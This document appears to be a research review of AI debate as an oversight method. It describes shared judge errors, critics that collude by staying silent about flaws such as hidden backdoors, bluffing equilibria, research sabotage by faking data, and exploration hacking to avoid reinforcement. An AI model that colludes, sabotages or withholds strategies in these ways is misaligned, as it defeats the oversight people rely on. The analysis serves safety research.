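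This happens partly because a judge that holds a false belief will accept answers that repeat it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own provider, and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating matters for scalable oversight, where a weaker model judges a stronger one and may reject correct answers it couldn't have produced itself.

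The evidence that judges favour their own model family is more mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Those answers included the judge's own, so this may partly be a preference for its own work. The effects were much smaller in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where Gemma and Llama judges preferred their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, and a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family preference after removing differences in answer quality and question difficulty. Controlling for quality is important because a judge may rate its own family highly when that family's answers are better.

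A judge's general preference for one model family may not harm training, because adding the same bonus to every answer doesn't change how the answers rank. The preference harms training when the bonus is larger for wrong answers, which is likely when the proposer and judge share a false belief.

### Copies of the same model

In self-play, the proposer and critic have the same weights, but their blind spots don't overlap completely because they do different tasks. A model that makes an arithmetic slip in one attempt out of ten will often notice the slip when it checks the finished solution. Elasky and colleagues' critics were copies of the proposers, and some of them still helped the judge considerably. A copy is much less useful when the model has learned something false. If its training data misstated how two drugs interact, the critic will probably approve the dangerous prescription that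 the proposer recommended.

Hossain and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Two judges trained further from the same model, with only the random seed changed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two judges shared more errors than unrelated judges did, but many of their errors still differed.

Using a copy of the proposer as the critic also has an advantage. Prover–estimator debate works only if the critic has access to what the proposer knows, which a separately trained critic may lack. Replacing the copy with a different model may remove some shared errors but create gaps in the critic's knowledge that the proposer can exploit.

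The judge's similarity to the players matters too. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had a similar architecture and training data to the players. The researchers warn that people overseeing a superhuman system, or a weak trusted model overseeing a much stronger one, might fail in quite different ways than this judge did.

### When a critic gains by staying silent

Competing systems share a blind spot when neither detects a flaw, and they collude when the critic detects it but doesn't report it. More knowledge can fix a shared blind spot but not collusion, which depends on what the critic gains by not reporting the flaw.

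Under a strictly zero-sum reward, the two systems can't both gain from a deal. If their rewards always add up to one, any arrangement that raises the proposer's reward from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the critic's from 0.6 to 0.5. Repeated play doesn't change this by itself. The proposer could promise to lose some later debates in return, but the total reward over the series is still fixed, so the two can't both do better than they would by competing.

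Small changes to the reward can make a deal between the players worthwhile. Suppose a developer discourages long debates by deducting 0.1 from both players whenever a debate runs to its full length. Two equally matched players who always argue to the end earn 0.4 each on average. If they take turns conceding immediately, they average 0.5 each. Each has a reason to keep the deal as long as the other will retaliate for a breach. Training that credits each player only with its reward from the current debate works against the deal, because the player whose turn it is to concede would earn more by arguing.

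The post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that the zero-sum assumption is critical to debate, and that changes which look helpful may break it. One example is a penalty for inconclusive debates. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, but both get −1 if the judge can't decide. A critic knows of a real flaw that is hard to explain. If it raises the flaw, it has a 40% chance of convincing the judge and a 60% chance of leaving the judge undecided, for an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If it stays silent, it loses but gets 0, which is better. If both players instead get 0.5 when the judge is undecided, raising the flaw gives an average reward of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the critic does better by raising it.

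Allowing the critic to agree with the proposer creates a similar risk. If the judge trusts unanimous answers and both players win when it accepts one, they can win by agreeing on a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models on this reward, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

Zero-sum rewards provide no protection if both players care about something outside the game. Suppose a model and its critic both want some software to contain a hidden backdoor. The critic would get a reward of 1 for pointing out the backdoor but values the backdoor at 5, so it has reason to stay silent. What the two models stand to gain is then not zero-sum, even though the developer's rewards are. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) says such debaters might form a single collective agent, and warns that debate's safety guarantees could then fail.

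Copies of a model may find this kind of cooperation particularly easy because they are likely to have the same goals. In self-play, the same weights also produce both players, so their combined reward is one no matter who wins. A model that cared only about the combined reward would have no reason to expose a flaw. Crediting the critic's words only with the critic's reward should train this indifference away, provided the critic sometimes points out flaws. If the model deliberately never did so, there would be no such behavior to reinforce.

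### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Eric Drexler argues that developers can make collusion very difficult, even among superintelligent systems. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates this argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes using many different systems to suggest plans, criticize them, carry them out and monitor the results, while people make the decisions. Collusion would then require every relevant system to take part, and a single honest critic could make it fail.

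Ordinary debate meets few of Drexler's conditions:

| What makes collusion harder, according to Drexler | Debate between two copies |
|---|---|
| Many players | Two |
| One defector is enough to spoil the plan | Yes, if the judge can follow the critic |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Opposed rewards, but the same history |
| Few channels of communication | Each player reads the other's statements |
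| Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Several rounds in full view |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | The players know nearly the same things |

Suppose ten critics review a flaw, one report is enough to expose it, and each critic has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 3%. If all ten are copies that make the same choice, the chance of silence is 70%. Adding critics therefore helps against both collusion and blind spots when the critics act independently, but copies add little protection.

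Drexler also suggests restricting what each system learns about the wider situation and using fixed models that treat each problem as new. A critic that can't remember earlier debates can't reward the proposer for keeping an old bargain. He considers these measures practical because developers already have other reasons to use specialized systems and independent reviewers.

Critics object that if twenty systems far smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way. They might not even need to communicate, because each could predict which others would cooperate in return and cooperate with those. Training systems on opposed rewards might not give them opposed goals, and even systems with different goals may both prefer that people be unable to shut them down. In practice, it is also hard to keep language models ignorant of their situation because they learn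 from much of the same text, and developers may struggle to control communication between systems connected to the internet.

These objections are strongest against systems that have lasting goals and can reason well about one another, and much weaker against a model that checks one proof, keeps no memory and returns a short verdict. Drexler's argument requires only that some workable arrangement exists, so finding a bad one doesn't refute it. But a developer has to know that the arrangement it uses works, and Drexler's essay offers no experiments that could show this.

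### What reduces the overlap

There is much more evidence about reducing shared errors. Using models from different providers helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from a single provider. Chen found slightly lower correlations across model families than within them (0.46 against 0.53 on one set of questions, 0.38 against 0.40 on another). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent ones.

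Using models from different families can still help with particular biases. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading appeals to authority reduced a Qwen model's factual accuracy to 66.5%. Adding an auditor from the same family raised it to 74%, but an auditor from another family did better on three of the four biases tested. The best auditor depended on the bias, so a developer would need to know which bias to worry about when choosing one.

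Mixing strong and weak models reduced overlap more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of much smaller ones. On their figures, a leading judge was wrong about 11% of the time and a small one about 34%. Two leading judges would both be wrong on about 5.5% of items, and a leading judge and a small one on about 4.8%. A small judge would therefore catch about as many of a leading judge's errors as a second leading judge would, but it would also raise many more false objections. Adding five small judges to the six leading ones doubled the independent information. Compared with the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on the other (71.3% against 68.0%).

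Panels of reward models seem to benefit more from differences introduced early in training than from differences added at the end. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to select summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model scored them above the original model's summaries. The rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for panels whose members differed only in their final training, and 90% for panels whose members had different pretraining. All of the reward models, including the larger one, were trained on the same human preferences, so the experiment couldn't show whether different preference data would have removed their shared bias toward lists and long summaries.

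There is less evidence on giving systems different information. In the experiments that hid a story from the judge, both debaters read the same story, so the results don't show whether a critic with its own sources would catch more of the proposer's errors. Separate sources would presumably help if the proposer's mistake came from a faulty document that the critic never saw, but they wouldn't help if both systems misunderstood the subject.

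Low correlation between judges on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee protection under training, so developers also need to test whether exploits transfer from one judge to another. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that exploits learned against two of its judges partly fooled a judge from another family, while those learned against the weakest judge hardly fooled it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one kind of judge learned adversarial outputs that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses other strong models as judges. When exploits transfer like this, a second judge's approval is weak evidence of quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends checking panels of judges for exploit transfer and real task quality as well as agreement.

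Measuring real quality requires something outside the panel, such as a program's test results, a laboratory measurement or an expert who has investigated the answer. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment with school mathematics problems, five judges picked from 32 answers to each problem. The panel chose a correct answer about 10% of the time, nearly three percentage points more often than a single judge. But at least one correct answer was available for about 37% of problems, and an exact check of the final answer would have found it.

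External checks can reveal a shared blind spot even when they are too expensive to use on every answer. If 2% of the answers that a panel accepts are wrong, checking 149 randomly chosen accepted answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Developers need to sample answers from the trained proposer and repeat the check as training continues, because flaws that training makes common may be almost absent from earlier answers.

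## When training settles on an outcome that misleads the judge

Competing systems can mislead a judge even if they share no blind spots and have no reason to collude. The game they play may have no honest equilibrium, or it may have misleading equilibria as well as an honest one. Training may then reach a misleading equilibrium, or none at all. A proof that an honest equilibrium exists is therefore only weak evidence that training will reach it. Economists have studied similar problems with lawyers, lobbyists and advertisers for decades.

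### Competing persuaders

A common defence of adversarial courts is that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines this view for parties who can withhold facts but can't lie about them.

A sophisticated judge may not need competition to learn the truth. Suppose a seller can prove the quality of a car on a scale from 1 to 10, but proves only that it is at least 4. A buyer who assumes the worst will value the car at 4, so a seller whose car is a 7 gains by proving it. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller wants and what the seller could have proved. A naive buyer who takes "at least 4" to mean about 7 will overpay for a car that is a 4.

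Competition can protect the naive judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a court has to estimate a loss that was really $60,000. The plaintiff proves only that it was at least $50,000, and the court settles on $80,000. The defendant then gains by producing the full accounts. If the court had settled on $50,000, the plaintiff would have produced them. $60,000 is the only estimate at which neither side gains by adding evidence, and the court reaches it without having to think about anyone's motives.

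This argument works only if each side can produce the accounts and the court can check them. If the accounts could be forged, the plaintiff might claim $100,000 and the defendant $20,000 whatever the true loss was, so the court would hear the same two claims in every case. In debates between models, an input that makes a program fail is like the genuine accounts. The objection that a research plan is naive is more like a forgery, because a critic can make it about any plan.

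Statements that nobody can check are sometimes still useful. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that biased experts can usually reveal everything if the question has more than one dimension, however strongly their interests conflict. Suppose a council has to choose the size of a park and its budget. One expert is biased only toward a larger park, and the other only toward a larger budget. The council can ask the first expert about the budget and the second about the size. This wouldn't work in a zero-sum debate, because the players care only about the judge's score and want to move it in opposite directions.

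### What the parties choose to find out

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models parties who choose what to investigate before anyone knows the answer. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor working alone would choose an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, so 60% of defendants are convicted. A defence attorney alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both take part, the only equilibrium is full disclosure, because either attorney can add to what the judge knows but can't take anything away.

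The result depends on how the judge's belief affects the reward. Suppose the prosecutor's reward were the judge's estimated probability of guilt, instead of 1 for a conviction. With full disclosure, the prosecutor would earn 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.3. With no disclosure, the judge's estimate would stay at 30%, so the prosecutor would also earn 0.3. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that any amount of disclosure is an equilibrium when rewards are opposed in this way.

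That may matter for debate. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each player according to its share of the judge's votes. If those shares track the judge's confidence and the judge is perfectly rational, the players have no incentive to look for new evidence. But a critic that already knows of a flaw still gains by revealing it.

Even the attorneys disclose less if they share an interest. In another version of the example, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the trial may reveal whether the confession came from torture. Both attorneys want to keep terrorist organizations from learning this. If they give secrecy a weight of 16 and winning the case a weight of 1, disclosure can stop once the judge's estimate is at most 25% or at least 75%. If secrecy's weight is 25 or more, there is an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing.

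Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in that last case, because if one attorney discloses everything, the other's silence makes no difference. Both attorneys would still prefer that neither disclosed anything. When a game has several equilibria that differ only in how much they reveal, no party prefers a more revealing one. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore find it reasonable to pay special attention to the least revealing one.

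Their theorem also assumes that investigation is free and that the judge can absorb any amount of information, so no party can hide the facts among useless messages. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic won almost every debate as its critiques grew longer, which wouldn't have happened with such a judge.

Adding a second party can leave the judge less informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing checkable information is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose more. Suppose one party alone would reveal a fact 60% of the time, but each of two parties would independently reveal it only 30% of the time. With two parties, the judge would see the fact only 51% of the time. If concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, each party may reveal more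 when the other does.

### A critic that objects to everything

In a hypothetical game, 70% of a proposer's answers are correct, and a critic objects to every answer. The critic gets a reward of 1 whenever the judge rejects an answer. It can bluff with a stock objection that would fit any answer, or it can search for a real flaw, which subtracts 0.05 from its reward. If the answer has one, the critic describes it. Otherwise it uses the stock objection.

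The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict. It can ignore the objection and accept the answer, or spend 0.1 to read the objection closely. Close reading lets it recognize a real flaw and reject the answer. The average payoffs are:

| Critic | Judge ignores objections | Judge reads objections |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs | critic 0, judge 0.7 | critic 0, judge 0.6 |
| Searches | critic −0.05, judge 0.7 | critic 0.25, judge 0.9 |

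If the critic raises objections without looking for real flaws and the judge ignores them, neither gains by changing strategy alone. The critic would spend effort finding flaws that the judge never reads about, and the judge would spend effort reading empty objections. The judge accepts every wrong answer. Because the proposer earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong, training on these verdicts does not push it toward correct answers.

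There is also an equilibrium in which the critic searches and the judge reads, and both players prefer it. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. Reading is worthwhile for the judge only if the critic searches in more than a third of debates, and searching is worthwhile for the critic only if the judge reads more than a sixth of objections. If the critic starts by searching in 10% of debates and the judge by reading 10% of objections, the critic learns to bluff more and the judge learns to read less. If both rates start at 50%, the players move towards the equilibrium they prefer.

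A developer can avoid this outcome by fixing the judge's behaviour. If the judge always reads, searching is the critic's best choice from the start. But the fixed behaviour may itself be flawed. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge, for example, mostly stopped checking answers for itself once a critic was present.

With a fixed judge, a zero-sum debate has only two players, so all its equilibria give each player the same average reward. The proposer and critic therefore can't settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both than another. They can still mislead the judge, either because the judge's errors let a false answer win or because a false answer and a true one earn the same reward. Protocols that make honesty a dominant strategy avoid the problem of choosing between equilibria, but only when their assumptions about the judge and the available arguments hold.

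### Learning to play an equilibrium

Even if every equilibrium is honest, the players still have to find one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for games with as many moves as there are possible sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> possible statements of 100 words, so a method that considers each one separately can't work.

The measure of learning here is *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the best single move in every round. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average play is close to a Nash equilibrium. An older algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader achieves low regret using an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to the opponent's past moves. The algorithm first adds random noise to the payoffs, because an opponent can exploit predictable replies.

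With N possible moves and T rounds, total regret grows at most in proportion to √(T ln N). For 10<sup>400</sup> moves, ln N is only about 921, so average regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls to about 0.1 after 92,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm gives a similar guarantee for games that aren't zero-sum, where play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this looser condition, including the one in which the critic bluffs and the judge ignores it.

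The guarantee covers average play over all of training, not the final model. In the two-number game that illustrates cycling in GANs, the players circle the equilibrium forever, but their average position over each lap is the equilibrium. To benefit from this, a developer would have to save many versions of the model and pick one at random for each question, instead of deploying the last one. Testing a model against opponents from other stages of training, as Arnesen and colleagues did, can reveal cycling, but not whether the winning strategy is honest.

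The oracle is also a strong assumption, because producing a critic that always finds the best reply is most of what training is meant to achieve.

Chen and colleagues tested noise on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, with GPT-3.5 playing both debaters and the judge. They added noise to the scores the debaters saw, made the debaters' choice of words more random, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer more often than in ordinary debate (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because they tried three variants and used a one-tailed test. They also didn't train the players, so the experiment couldn't test whether learning reaches an equilibrium.

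### Prover–estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou did train players, using the prover–estimator protocol. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each debate began with a claim that a certain option was the right answer to a QuALITY question. The players narrowed this claim down to one subclaim, and the estimator gave probabilities along the way. Stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge and decided the last subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

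Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned every iteration by comparing its probabilities with the stronger models' verdicts. Its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always outputs 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The prover learned by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

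Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score fluctuated widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better in 120 iterations, which took four days.

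Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged to degenerate strategies. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how gradient training works, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their measurements don't support so strong a conclusion, because a prover that has barely changed hasn't converged to a new strategy. The prover had at most 20 updates in the main run, and the penalty discouraged large changes.

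The estimator's failure is even harder to blame on incentives. It was trained directly on the verdicts, like an ordinary forecaster, and didn't have to win anything. The prover barely changed, so the estimator also saw much the same kind of subclaim throughout. Its failure more likely came from incoherent subclaims, noisy verdicts, too little training or a model too weak for the task. Guan and Hou mention most of these among their limitations. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

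It does show that a developer can't assume the estimator will play close to its best response, as the theorem requires. Guan and Hou propose a better sequence of experiments: make the final verdicts reliable, collect coherent subclaims, train the estimator on them until it is well calibrated, and only then train both players together. If a capable estimator got worse at that last step even with reliable verdicts, that would be much better evidence of a structural mismatch.

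### From winning debates to honest answers

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on this kind of training. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an offline data centre. The agent works for about 12 hours on a question that would take people a week or two, then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The argument has four steps:

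1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. At every such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers at most a small fraction ε′ of the time.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The uninformative equilibrium in the game above would satisfy the first step, since neither player could gain by changing strategy. It would fail the second step, which requires every equilibrium to be honest.

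The sketch supports the second step by comparing debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each branch. Debate should give nearly the same answers as this full process with far less work, and those answers should be true. But obfuscated arguments could make debate's answers differ from those of the full process, and the full process could itself give false answers.

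An argument might, for instance, change the meaning of a word. Suppose Alice argues that a drug is suitable for children. One subclaim is that every safe drug is suitable for children, where "safe" means free of serious side effects. Another is that this drug is safe, where "safe" means only that it passed an early trial. Each subclaim is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge who sees one subclaim at a time won't notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination penalizes such inconsistencies, but prover–estimator debate doesn't, so a perfectly trained Alice could keep using them.

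The fourth step depends partly on how many bad actions occur in a single run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run, 1% of them are bad, and effective sabotage needs 30 bad actions. A run then has ten bad actions on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But the average would also be 1% if one run in 100 consisted entirely of bad actions and the rest had none, and that one run would have far more than 30. The developer therefore needs to know whether errors cluster in the same run, not just how common they are. Resetting the data centre between runs should stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several of them, though copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

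Continued training limits the damage from changes in the agent's behaviour, but not from errors in the reward. If one decision can do harm of at most *h*, and developers retrain after every *k* decisions, the sketch's bound on total harm over T decisions is proportional to

*hk*√T + *h*ε′T

The first term covers the time it takes training to catch up, and the second covers the errors that remain at equilibrium. With *k* = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the terms are equal after a million decisions if we ignore constants. After that, the second is larger, and retraining more often doesn't reduce it.

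### When a model declines to explore

The weakest part of the sketch is the first step. A developer can see that reward has stopped rising, but this also happens when players get stuck. The sketch's evidence that training can find a global equilibrium comes from much simpler games, in which a table can list every strategy. According to the sketch, the main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

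If a critic never exposes a certain kind of flaw, training can't reinforce exposing it. The reward still levels off, and the proposer may learn that answers with that flaw win.

The other three steps then fail too. The bound on errors at equilibrium doesn't apply, because the players aren't at an equilibrium. Continued training doesn't help if it relies on the same silent critic. And if the proposer learns to use the hidden flaw in 20% of its actions, a run of 1,000 actions will contain 200 bad ones, but the developer planned for only about ten.

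The sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. It suggests several ways to look for one:

- Freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably wasn't missing much.
- Sample many critiques from a model that developers trust and keep the best. If these beat the trained critic's, it has been leaving reward unclaimed.
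- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Deliberately create models that avoid exploring, then test which training methods overcome this.

Each test has an obvious weakness. A critic that refused to explore the first time may refuse again, so the first test is more convincing with a different model as critic. A trusted model may be too weak to find what the trained model is hiding. According to the sketch, nobody knows how to get robust guarantees, and getting them will probably require new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

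Still, a developer would only have to decide whether a model could have earned more reward, not whether it is scheming, which is hard to define. The same evidence would also help with failures that involve no intent. For example, KataGo had no incentive to hide its weakness to ring attacks, but self-play still left them almost unexplored.

Better exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. If the judge can be fooled by bluffs, a critic that tries more strategies will discover those bluffs sooner.
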